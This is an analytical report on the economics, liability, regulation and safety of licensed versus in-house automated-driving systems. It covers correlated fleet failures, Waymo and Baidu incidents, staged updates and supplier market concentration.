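Common standards let a supplier use the same evidence in many countries. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European association of car suppliers, welcomes the new UN rules because they reduce the differences between type approval and self-certification. It also warns that excessive data storage requirements would raise costs and complicate vehicle designs. Suppliers have an interest in simpler rules, but such rules would still save money.

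The same standards can also help many systems compete. All tyre makers have to pass the same tests, and carmakers still have plenty of brands to choose from. A new supplier with a recognised approval doesn't need a famous name to convince its first customer. UN Regulation 171 is written to be "technologically neutral", so it doesn't require lidar or an end-to-end model.

Whether carmakers license or build their systems probably depends on how much a developer has to spend to prove its system is safe. A short track test would allow dozens of systems. If regulators required the 275 million miles without a death that RAND calculated, only a few developers could comply. The UN rules for Level 3 and above are less demanding. They accept a combination of simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. They still require a safety organisation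 and years of monitoring, which small in-house programmes will struggle to afford. Common standards are therefore likely to reduce the number of carmakers with their own Level 3 systems, but they leave room for several suppliers.

### Who pays after a crash

The driver is responsible at Level 2 and the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards, but an insurer often pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from someone else.

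| Situation | Who usually pays first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The driver's or owner's insurer | The carmaker or supplier too, if a defect contributed |
| Level 3, with the system driving | In Germany and Britain, the car's insurer | The carmaker or supplier, if the system was at fault |
| Level 4 robotaxi | The operator or its insurer | The carmaker or supplier, if it isn't also the operator |

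Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer has to compensate the victims. They don't have to work out which company wrote the software. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was legally at fault, which might be the carmaker or the supplier.

At Level 2 the driver is responsible for the driving, but the carmaker can still be held partly liable for a crash. In 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. If Tesla had licensed the system, the family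 could have sued the supplier as well.

### Whether a licence moves liability to the supplier

A licence can move the cost of a crash to the supplier, but it generally can't remove the carmaker's liability to the victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If defective driving software injures someone, the victim can claim the full amount from either the carmaker or the supplier, and no contract between them can limit that right.

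If the carmaker or the supplier pays compensation, it can then try to recover some or all of the money from the other, and the licence contract can affect how much it gets back. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the car's design or the carmaker's instructions. Suppose a carmaker mounts a camera lower than the supplier advised, and the car fails to detect a child behind a hedge. The supplier could blame the camera's position, while the carmaker could argue that the software should have slowed the car. A carmaker that develops its own system avoids this dispute but has no supplier to share the bill.

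A supplier's promise to reimburse the carmaker is also worth only as much as the supplier can pay. If the contract capped reimbursement at one year's licence fees, a supplier charging Momenta's estimated fee of $280 per car would owe at most $28 million on 100,000 cars. That is less than Tesla's share of the compensation in the Florida case, even without the punitive damages. So carmakers have a good reason to prefer rich or well-insured suppliers, especially at Level 3, where they can no longer blame an inattentive driver.

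### Rules that split the world market

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned some Chinese and Russian technology from connected cars. The ban covers software that links a car to outside networks and driving software for Level 3 and above. It applies to software starting with model year 2027, cars from which are already on sale, and to connectivity hardware starting with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese control also can't sell new connected cars containing the covered technology in the United States, even if they build the cars there.

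The rule doesn't cover Momenta's Level 2 software as driving software, because its definition includes only systems that can perform the whole driving task. But the car would need non-Chinese software to send recordings and receive updates, and the carmaker couldn't later switch to Momenta's Level 3 version. The rule exempts software from before 17 March 2026 only if no Chinese-controlled company alters it afterwards, so the exemption is of little use for a driving system that needs regular updates.

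Since October 2021, China has required companies to keep "important" car data in the country and to pass a government security assessment before sending any of it abroad. This category includes video of the car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates, as much footage of city driving does. Foreign companies also need a licensed Chinese partner to record precise road and location data, because Chinese law treats this as surveying.

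These rules stop a supplier from freely pooling data from China with data from elsewhere. This may reduce accuracy only modestly, since even halving a pool raises the error only slightly. The loss of scale could be more serious. At a $280 fee, an in-house Level 2 system broke even at about 3.1 million cars. A carmaker that equips 5 million cars with one system easily passes that volume, but if it has to develop two unrelated systems for 2.5 million cars each, neither breaks even. In practice, the two systems would share some code and tools, so the loss of scale would be smaller.

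Trade barriers favour suppliers that are strong in one region, and carmakers that use a different supplier in each region, as Mercedes does and Volkswagen reportedly plans to. Tesla's in-house system faces the same limits on Chinese data as a foreign supplier's, so developing software in-house doesn't remove those limits.

Rules on hands-free driving also differ between markets. China prohibits it at both Level 2 and Level 3, according to S&P Global, while UN Regulation 171 allows it on motorways at Level 2 and the United States never formally banned it. Europe may add its own restrictions. Popa reports that when Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia announced plans in October 2026 to put self-driving cars on French roads, France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, promised faster rules but insisted on strict data-sovereignty requirements.

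### S-CORE and shared open-source software

Carmakers can also share basic software and compete on the rest. In 2025, 11 European companies agreed to develop open-source car software together, according to S&P Global. Three were carmakers (BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen), and the rest, including Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF, supply parts or software.

Their work goes into S-CORE, an open-source project hosted by the Eclipse Foundation. S-CORE is middleware, a layer that connects a car's operating system to its applications. For example, it might carry camera images to the driving model and steering commands back to the car. The partners hope to avoid developing and testing the same basic code several times, and to share the work of showing that it meets safety rules.

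S-CORE doesn't include a driving model, so a carmaker still has to write or license the most expensive part. But it could make changing suppliers cheaper if the suppliers' systems all run on the same middleware. Suppose it cuts the cost of switching from $200 million to $150 million. For a carmaker with 500,000 cars still to build, the largest fee increase a supplier could impose would fall from $400 to $300 a car. Shared middleware would also make it easier to replace a licensed system with an in-house one.

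Shared control of S-CORE also matters. Many companies can contribute to the project, so no single rival decides what happens to it. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has released its whole vehicle operating system, Halo OS, as open source, but S&P Global doubts that other carmakers will rely on it, since Li Auto controls its development.

Open-source code leaves carmakers with more of the legal risk. The EU's liability directive exempts free software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a carmaker that builds such code into a car is still liable if the code causes a crash. The carmaker could try to recover the damages from the supplier of a licensed component, but it may have nobody to claim from if the code is open-source, unless it pays a company such as Bosch to supply and support a tested version.

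## What happens when many brands share the same fault

Any mistake in shared code such as S-CORE ends up in every car that uses it. The risk is greater with a licensed driving system, because it decides how the car drives. The main safety argument for keeping several systems on the road is that it avoids such correlated failures.

### Ten systems or one

Suppose a country has ten million cars with automated driving. Either ten systems run a million cars each, or one system runs them all. Each system has a 2% chance per year of a serious flaw, independent of the others, and a flaw causes 100 crashes that year for every million cars using that system.

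| | Ten systems | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one flaw in a year | 18% | 2% |
| Crashes caused by one flaw | 100 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of yearly crashes | 44 | 140 |

The averages are equal because a single system has a tenth as many chances to go wrong, but each flaw affects ten times as many cars. The chance that at least one of ten systems has a flaw is 1 − 0.98^10. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is 100 × √(10 × 0.02 × 0.98) with ten systems and 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) with one.

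With ten systems, the country would have a flaw about once every five years, and two or more in fewer than 2% of years. With one system, flaws would occur 50 years apart on average, but each would cause 1,000 crashes.

Spreading the same number of crashes over several years doesn't help the victims, but it does matter to insurers and governments. Insurers depend on claims being mostly unrelated, and need more capital if thousands can arrive together. A government faced with 1,000 crashes from one cause might ban the system from every car at once.

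Even in the bad year, the flaw in the shared system would add only 0.5% to the number of ordinary crashes. American police record roughly 6 million crashes a year among nearly 300 million vehicles, or about 200,000 for every ten million vehicles. If the shared system also prevented 1% more of these crashes than ten separate systems would, it would save 2,000 crashes every year. So unless flaws are far more destructive than in this example, the quality of the systems matters more than their number.

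### When a shared system is still safer

The example may overstate the shared system's risk by giving it the same 2% chance of a flaw as each of the ten separate systems. A supplier with ten brands' money to spend on testing might release fewer flaws, and could fix every car with one update. The table shows how large the shared system's advantage has to be, compared with ten systems whose flaws last all year.

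| To match ten separate systems on | The shared system needs |
|---|---|
| Average crashes | No advantage, and any advantage makes it better |
| Standard deviation | Flaws a tenth as likely, or fixed in just under a third of the time |
| Crashes caused by one flaw | Flaws fixed in a tenth of the time |

A larger fleet reveals a flaw sooner but has more crashes while the flaw is being fixed. Suppose engineers recognise a flaw after its tenth crash and then need 30 days to fix every car. In the shared fleet, the tenth crash comes after about four days and another 82 follow during the repair, for a total of 92. In a fleet of one million, the tenth crash comes after 37 days and eight more follow, for a total of 18.

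With the shared system, the bad year is still five times worse, but the average falls to 1.8 crashes a year, compared with 3.6 for the ten separate systems. The separate systems do worse on average because each developer has to wait for ten crashes in its own cars.

The shared system has this advantage only if the supplier hears about every brand's crashes. If each carmaker keeps its reports to itself and acts only after its own tenth crash, a flaw in the shared system causes 182 crashes. The average is then 3.6 crashes a year, the same as with separate systems, but the bad year is ten times worse.

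### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo's robotaxis provide the best evidence of how long a repair takes. In April 2026 they drove past closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times. On 18 May another seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

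Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents. It began updating the 3,871 affected cars four weeks later, on 16 June. It started returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the restriction began, and finished the updates on 29 June.

But Waymo had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but that three more cars entered one a few days later.

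On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. None of the autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury. Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet, and was still working on a fix at the end of November.

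No recall seems to have covered one licensed driving system across several carmakers' brands yet, but this Waymo recall comes close. It covers the company's fifth-generation system, which runs in Jaguars, and its sixth-generation system, which Waymo first installed in vans built by the Chinese company Zeekr. The fault evidently persisted despite the different vehicles and newer sensors.

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June recall as Waymo's sixth, so the two in November bring the total to eight. The table shows the six most recent. NHTSA published Waymo's earlier filings as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) on barriers, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on floods.

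| Recall | Cars | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | New software, first released six months before the recall |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Cars set off again before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | Every car updated before the recall, but NHTSA doubts that it worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars could slow down for a flooded lane and then enter it | Weather limits and new maps by 20 April, with a full fix still to come when Waymo filed |
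| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway roadworks | Every car updated within two weeks, but similar incidents followed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No fix yet, so no freeway rides |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars could mishandle an officer's signals at a junction | Update completed on 6 November |

The school-bus recall is another case of a fast repair that may have failed. Most of the violations NHTSA is investigating happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Over-the-air updates let a company change every car within days, but its engineers still have to find a change that works. The 30 days in the earlier example may therefore be too short.

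Repairs are also simpler for Waymo than they would be for a supplier. Waymo owns all its cars, so it doesn't have to notify dealers or wait for owners to accept an update. A supplier would have to work through each carmaker and, in some countries, each carmaker's approval authority.

Software is at least easier to replace than hardware. Airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata could explode and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. American recalls covered about 67 million of these airbags, in cars from 19 carmakers. Mechanics had to replace each one, which took years. A defect in a widely used lidar or camera could lead to a similar recall, even if every carmaker wrote its own driving software.

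Withdrawing a good system also does harm. Suppose the shared system prevents a fifth of the 200,000 crashes that its ten million cars would otherwise have each year. Switching it off everywhere for 37 days, the length of Waymo's first freeway pause, would lead to about 4,000 extra crashes, four times as many as the flaw would cause in a year. Waymo paused only freeway driving and kept its cars on ordinary streets. A regulator of a shared system should likewise try to switch off only the faulty function.

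### Robotaxis that all stop at once

A fleet can also fail without any car driving badly. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company told Bloomberg that they handled 7,000 dark lights that day (*Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025).

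Waymo's cars can request confirmation from remote staff when the software has low confidence in a decision. The blackout caused more of these requests than Waymo could answer, Smart Cities Dive reports, and cars stood still at junctions or in the middle of them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). It then announced an update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

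A remote centre staffed for average demand can run smoothly for years and still be far too small when many cars need help at once. Suppose 500 cars each send a request every two hours, and each request takes two minutes to answer. About eight people can handle that if the requests arrive evenly. If a blackout makes every car send a request every ten minutes, the company needs 100 people.

The larger failure happened in Wuhan, where Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had more than 1,000 cars. Many of them began stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more (The Express Tribune, 2026). Some were on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Nobody was reported injured, but videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stalled cars from behind (Wang, *Baidu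 robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

The police blamed a "system failure". Apollo Go's customer service mentioned network problems, while industry insiders thought a built-in safety response might have stopped the cars, according to EVMagz. All three explanations could be true, since a car that loses its connection may stop because its designers considered that the safest response. Stopping is often safest for one car on a quiet street, but it is much less safe when 100 cars do it at once, some of them in the middle lanes of a ring road.

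In an earlier incident in San Francisco, 20 Cruise robotaxis lost contact with their remote centre and trapped a driver in a traffic jam, Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. Walford reports that Waymo is planning a fleet of 20,000 cars.

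Private cars are less exposed to this kind of failure because somebody is usually in the driver's seat. At Level 2, the driver can take over. The risk is greater at Level 3, where thousands of drivers might have to take over within the same few minutes, some of them after looking away for half an hour.

### Whether separate systems fail independently

The calculation for ten systems assumed that their flaws were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. At the time, some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then using the output that most versions produced. If the teams' mistakes were unrelated, most versions would almost never be wrong at the same time.

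Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and on a few of those cases eight versions failed.

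The students hadn't copied each other, but some cases were harder than others, and different students went wrong on the same ones, sometimes through different mistakes. Driving probably has the same problem. A plastic bag that looks like a rock, or a police officer whose signals contradict the traffic light, is difficult for any driving system.

Knight and Leveson found that groups of three separate versions, deciding by vote, failed about 19 times less often than a typical single version. If the versions' mistakes had been independent, the reduction would have been several hundredfold. Variety still helped a great deal, although the result is often taken to mean that separate versions are useless.

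Driving systems may vary less than the students' programs because many share hardware, training data and training methods. Nvidia's computers are in the new Mercedes CLA and will be in Volvos. Any carmaker can start from Nvidia's Alpamayo models and datasets, so several in-house systems could inherit the same gaps in training. Most end-to-end models also learn by imitating human drivers, who rarely show how to recover from a bad position. Low sun can blind any camera, regardless of who wrote the software.

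Cummings writes that phantom braking has affected automated cars from many manufacturers, as well as ordinary cars with driver assistance. These companies had similar failures even though they wrote much of their software separately.

Researchers who study "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm, have found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data tended to fail the same people, though sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different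 companies had made them. If driving models behave the same way, competing systems could make more similar errors as they improve.

The table repeats the calculation for ten systems whose flaws are correlated to different degrees. The third column gives the number of fully independent systems that would produce the same year-to-year variation if the ten million cars were divided equally among them.

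| Correlation between flaws | Chance of a flaw in a second system, if one has a flaw | Equivalent number of independent systems | Standard deviation of yearly crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 5.3 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 2.7 | 85 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 140 |

Nobody has measured this correlation for driving systems, but even a modest value removes much of the benefit of having ten systems instead of three or four. At a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 102 crashes with three systems and 85 with ten. Going from one system to three reduces the standard deviation much more than going from three to ten.

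Carmakers have little reason to take that step for the public's sake. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) proved that employers ranking job applicants can each gain by switching to a more accurate algorithm, yet can all make worse hires on average once they share it. Carmakers face a similar incentive. Each one sensibly picks the best system it can get, and none of them bears the extra risk created when the others pick it too.

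Separate software doesn't protect companies from a regulator's reaction either. After the Wuhan failure, China suspended new licences for Level 4 cars. The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), although their cars hadn't stalled.

### Cyberattacks

Attackers look for flaws to exploit, so a driving system in ten million cars is a more attractive target than one in a million cars. An attacker can also wait until rush hour to exploit a flaw, while an accidental failure would happen then only by chance.

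In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet, through its entertainment system. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles from its Jeep, Dodge, Chrysler and Ram brands, which used similar equipment from the supplier Harman. NHTSA then examined Harman's equipment in other companies' cars and concluded that those cars didn't have the same weakness. So cars with the same supplier don't necessarily share every weakness, since carmakers connect the equipment in different ways.

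The update service is the most sensitive part of a shared system, because it can change the software in every car. Carmakers can reduce the danger by requiring that both they and the supplier approve each update, so that an attacker who breaks into only one company can't send software to the cars. They can also keep the steering and brakes on a separate network from the entertainment system.

A supplier's size also helps it defend its system. With ten customers, it can afford a better security team than most carmakers could, and once it knows about a flaw, it can fix it in every brand's cars. If ten carmakers each built their own system, each one might be easier to attack, but an attacker who wanted to stop a whole country's cars would have to break into all ten.

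### Staged updates

In a staged update, a company sends new software to a small share of its cars first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once rather than in stages, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many computers needed repair by hand.

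Suppose a supplier first updates 1% of ten million cars. If the new version causes one car in 1,000 to crash each day, the supplier will see about 100 crashes on the first day and can halt the rollout. Updating all the cars at once would lead to about 10,000 crashes that day.

Staging is much worse at catching rare flaws. The flaw in the earlier example causes 100 crashes a year per million cars, so the first 100,000 cars would have only about one crash every five weeks. The supplier would have to wait 110 days for a 95% chance of seeing one, and one crash wouldn't prove much. The supplier needs to track warning signs that occur more often, such as sharp braking without a cause, which can reveal a change within days.

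Waiting also does harm when the update is a repair. If a flaw causes 1,000 crashes a year, delaying the fix by 110 days would allow about 300 of them. Waymo made a good compromise in May by switching off freeway driving first, which let it install the new software over two weeks without leaving cars exposed to the flaw.

A supplier with several customers also has to decide whose cars get new software first. Starting with one brand would make its drivers test the software for everyone else, and would miss faults that occur only in other brands' cars. Starting with a small random sample of each brand's cars avoids both problems, provided each carmaker agrees and the approval authorities allow two versions on the road at once.

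Staging can't catch a fault that stays hidden until something unusual happens. Waymo's cars had presumably been sending requests to remote staff without trouble before the blackout. To find such faults, a company has to create the unusual event itself, for example by cutting the connection to cars on a test track or by sending its remote centre a hundred times the normal number of requests.

### Independent fallback systems

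A second system in the same car can take over when the first one fails. Suppose the main system mishandles one hazard in 10,000, and the fallback catches 99% of those mistakes. The car then fails once in a million hazards. But if both systems use the same cameras and the fallback catches only 90%, the car fails once in 100,000. Given the results from Knight and Leveson's students, it is safer to plan for the higher failure rate unless tests show that the two systems' failures are unrelated.

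Mobileye tries to make its subsystems fail independently by having one use only cameras and another only radar and lidar. This costs more, which is easier to justify for a robotaxi than for a cheap Level 2 car. False alarms from a fallback can also add to phantom braking.

The fallback should be able to drive the car to the hard shoulder or a side street using its own sensors and a stored map, without a network connection or help from remote staff. A fallback that stops the car in its lane would not have improved the situation in Wuhan. If a supplier provides the same fallback to every brand, it becomes another part they share, so a carmaker that licenses its main system might do better to get the fallback elsewhere.

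### Shared incident reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems. Crash reports alone would have missed Waymo's autumn incidents in closed lanes, because none caused a collision. American aviation has a broader system, run by NASA since 1976, that lets pilots confidentially report near misses and their own mistakes.

A similar system for cars would need to record the supplier and software version as well as the brand. Otherwise, a Nissan that drives into roadworks in Osaka and a Mercedes that does the same in Stuttgart would look like unrelated cases, even if both run the same model from Wayve. In the earlier example, pooled reports would reach ten crashes on the fourth day instead of the 37th.

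Carmakers may resist sharing reports of near misses, since the reports could embarrass them or help someone sue. The contract with the supplier could at least require each brand to send its reports to the supplier, and the supplier to warn all its customers. Developers of other systems would also benefit from shared reports. If Waymo shared its recordings of the closed lanes, a rival could replay them in a simulator to find out whether its own cars would also have driven into the lanes.

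## What a few dominant suppliers would do to competition

Brands that buy their driving system from the same supplier are exposed to its prices as well as its faults. A supplier with few rivals could raise its fee, delay improvements or insist that carmakers buy its chips too. Whether any supplier has that much power today depends heavily on which companies count as its competitors.

### Measuring concentration

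Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A market with one company scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with five equal companies scores 5 × 20² = 2,000. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

Momenta has 65% of China's independent urban NOA market and Huawei has 18%. The squares of those shares add up to about 4,550. The other 17% could add at most 289, if it all belonged to one company. DoNews puts the second-largest supplier at 14.5% instead of 18%, which barely changes the total.

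Market concentration is very different when in-house systems are counted. 鑫椤汽车's *25年智驾年度盘点*, a review of 2025 by a Chinese data provider, covers both kinds of system in electric and plug-in hybrid cars. It counts cars that Huawei sells jointly with carmakers under Huawei. The table gives the HHI for different markets, calculated from the review's market shares.

| Market in China | Largest company | HHI |
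|---|---|---|
| Independent urban NOA suppliers, March 2025 to February 2026 | Momenta, 65% | about 4,550 |
| All urban NOA suppliers, with all of Huawei's cars, 2025 | Huawei, 55% | about 4,140 |
| All urban NOA, including in-house, 2025 | Huawei, 27% | about 1,520 |
| High-end driving chips, 2025 | Nvidia, 50% | about 3,380 |

The market falls below the threshold when in-house systems are included. This count excludes Tesla, and adding it would probably lower the HHI further. Chips are much more concentrated than driving systems, partly because several carmakers with in-house software buy their chips from Nvidia.

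Gasgoo put Huawei's market share at about 43% and Momenta's at about 30% in April 2026. Those shares would give an HHI of at least 2,730, but they are probably for a narrower market.

### Choosing the right market

Suppose Momenta bought its rival DeepRoute. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two companies' shares. Among suppliers, Momenta had 31% and DeepRoute 11% in 2025, so the HHI would rise by about 670, and American authorities would presume that the merger harms competition. In the market that includes in-house systems, the HHI would rise by only about 160, to 1,680, so the presumption wouldn't apply.

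Chinese authorities might still object. According to a comparison by the law firm Freshfields, China treats a merger as likely to harm competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves it between 1,000 and 1,800. But China also treats a combined share of 15% to 25% as generally harmless, and Momenta and DeepRoute would have 20%.

To define a market, authorities often ask whether a company that controlled all of it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. On Momenta's estimated fee of $280, that increase would be $14 a car. In the earlier break-even example for a $750 million Level 2 system, it would lower the volume at which in-house development pays off from about 3.1 million cars to 2.8 million. Very few carmakers would start writing their own software because of that. For most carmakers, then, the relevant market probably includes only suppliers, and that market is highly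 concentrated.

A high market share isn't illegal in itself. Chinese law presumes that a company with at least half of a market is dominant, but the company can rebut this, and authorities can punish it only for abusing its position. Momenta would reach that threshold in the market for independent suppliers but would be far below it in the market as a whole.

### Suppliers that depend on one customer

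Market shares also don't measure the strength of the buyers. BYD's brands made about 70% of the cars with Momenta's urban system in 鑫椤汽车's count. Great Wall's brands made 86% of the cars with DeepRoute's system, and Aito alone made more than half of those with Huawei's.

BYD seems to use this position to get good terms from Momenta. No customer provided more than 21.6% of Momenta's revenue in 2025, so BYD's share of the revenue was far below its share of the cars. Part of the difference is due to other carmakers paying development fees for models not yet on sale, but BYD probably also pays a low fee per car. DoNews reports that Momenta admits in its prospectus that it lacks bargaining power. A small carmaker can't count on similar terms, so a supplier with little bargaining power over BYD could still have a lot over other carmakers.

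Momenta is becoming less dependent on big customers. Its five largest provided 87% of its revenue in 2023 and 63% in 2025.

### Bundles of chips and software

Huawei sells the most complete bundle, with its own chips, operating system, driving software and lidar. The 14 brands that 鑫椤汽车 lists as the main buyers of Huawei's lidar are the same 14 that use its urban driving system. Huawei had 43% of China's market for driver-assistance lidar in 2025, more than any specialist lidar maker, and evidently won that share by selling whole systems. According to Cao, the bundle lets carmakers catch up quickly but costs more, so it mainly suits cars priced above 200,000 yuan.

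Bundles save carmakers integration work, but they can shut out competitors that make only one of the parts. Suppose a chipmaker charges $400 for a chip and $500 for the chip with driving software. A rival that charges $280 for software alone would have to cut its fee to $100 to match the bundle. Momenta was losing money from its operations at about $280, so a software specialist couldn't survive on $100 for long.

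This kind of discount is hard to challenge in court. Under one test, American courts have subtracted the whole discount from the price of the contested product, here the software, and checked whether the result is below the cost of supplying it. Supplying one more copy of the software costs almost nothing, so a resulting price of $100 could pass, even though it would never pay for the research.

Nvidia could use such a bundle because so many developers already need its chips. Pony.ai and WeRide, which compete with each other in robotaxis, both presented new Level 4 computers with Nvidia's Thor chip in 2026, according to TechInsights' *2026 Beijing Auto Show* (2026). Nvidia also develops driving software with Mercedes, so it sells chips to companies whose software competes with its own.

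Qualcomm's package with Wayve gives carmakers an alternative. The president of the consultancy AutoPacific describes Qualcomm's platform as modular and open to components from many other suppliers (Kim, *Qualcomm’s Collaboration with Wayve Counters Nvidia’s L4 Autonomy Efforts*). Qualcomm has shipped more than 75 million AI-capable infotainment chips but only just over a million for driver assistance. It could therefore try to win driving contracts by offering discounts to carmakers that already buy its dashboard chips.

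Wayve has reasons to keep its software working on chips from several makers. Nvidia is a shareholder, and AMD, Arm and Qualcomm have since invested a combined $60 million, according to Futurum's *Will AMD, Arm, and Qualcomm’s Bet on Wayve Rewrite the Self-Driving Tech*. Futurum's analyst thinks these three want Wayve to require their designs rather than just support them. Even if they do, their money is only about 5% of what Wayve raised in the round, and each would want a different design.

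Momenta's software isn't tied to particular chips either, though that could change. Vimal (2026) reports in *Momenta, XHeart pick QNX OS for autonomous driving platform* that Momenta and the chipmaker XHeart are building a driving platform together. If Momenta improved its software first or only on XHeart's chips, carmakers would lose some of their current freedom to choose chips.

Nvidia's lead already looks less secure. In 2025, XPeng bought about a quarter of the Orin-X chips, Nvidia's main model in China, but XPeng and NIO are both switching to chips they designed themselves. *Smart-driving chips* (Liu, 2026) describes this as an effort by carmakers to rely less on Nvidia and Horizon Robotics. Yet Horizon is growing quickly. It had about 2% of high-end driving chips in 2025, by 鑫椤汽车's count, and 23% of chips for urban NOA in the first half of 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's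 *H1 2026 ADAS Chip Market* (2026). The two counts cover different categories of chips, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

A chipmaker could also buy a software supplier. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), China's market regulator published guidelines in December 2025 for reviewing "non-horizontal" mergers, those between companies that don't compete directly. Because bundles matter so much in this market, a chipmaker's purchase of a software supplier could do more harm than a merger between two small software companies.

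### Whether customers and data stay with the leader

Hold-up lets a supplier exploit carmakers that already depend on its system, but it protects the supplier's market share only if carmakers also find it hard to switch suppliers for new models. Cao Xudong, Momenta's chief executive, says ten people can adapt its system to a new car in less than three months. If that is typical, the engineering costs well under $1 million, and a rival with similar tools could replace the supplier on a carmaker's next model just as quickly.

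Momenta describes a loop in which data improves its model, a better model wins contracts, and the revenue pays for more computing power. Its customers' cars have driven more than 13 billion km, and it has selected over 100 million clips from that driving for training. If the loop were as powerful as Momenta suggests, smaller suppliers should be falling further behind.

The largest suppliers aren't yet pulling away from smaller ones. DeepRoute's installations grew by 2.7 times and those of Huawei's HI business by 1.6 times between January and October 2025, according to a white paper cited by China Daily (2026). This fits the scaling laws, which show diminishing returns from more data. Revenue from sales may help a leading supplier more than data does, since computing power and engineers cost money however much data a company has.

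### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Momenta had only 31 robotaxis in operation in 2025 but plans to have hundreds by the end of 2026. The robotaxis use the same driving model as its customers' cars, and Momenta trains that model on data from those cars. Carmakers are therefore helping to improve a service that might one day lead some people not to buy a car.

A few hundred robotaxis won't hurt car sales, but Momenta's incentives could change as its robotaxi business grows. If a robotaxi earned a profit of $10,000 a year and a licence earned $280 once, Momenta would gain from running one more robotaxi even if it lost 35 licences a year as a result. It might then keep its best software for its own robotaxis, or release it to carmakers a year later.

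So far, Momenta has involved its customers instead. It is preparing a robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi with Mercedes and the local company Lumo. A carmaker that supplies the vehicles or shares the revenue has less to fear, though small brands are unlikely to get such a deal.

Huawei's conflict of interest is more immediate. About 70% of the cars with its urban system are jointly branded models, made with SAIC, BAIC, Chery, JAC and Seres according to S&P Global (2025). HI customers such as Avatr and Voyah compete with these models for the same buyers, and have to trust Huawei not to give joint brands such as Aito the best features first.

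### Google's in-car software and Mobileye

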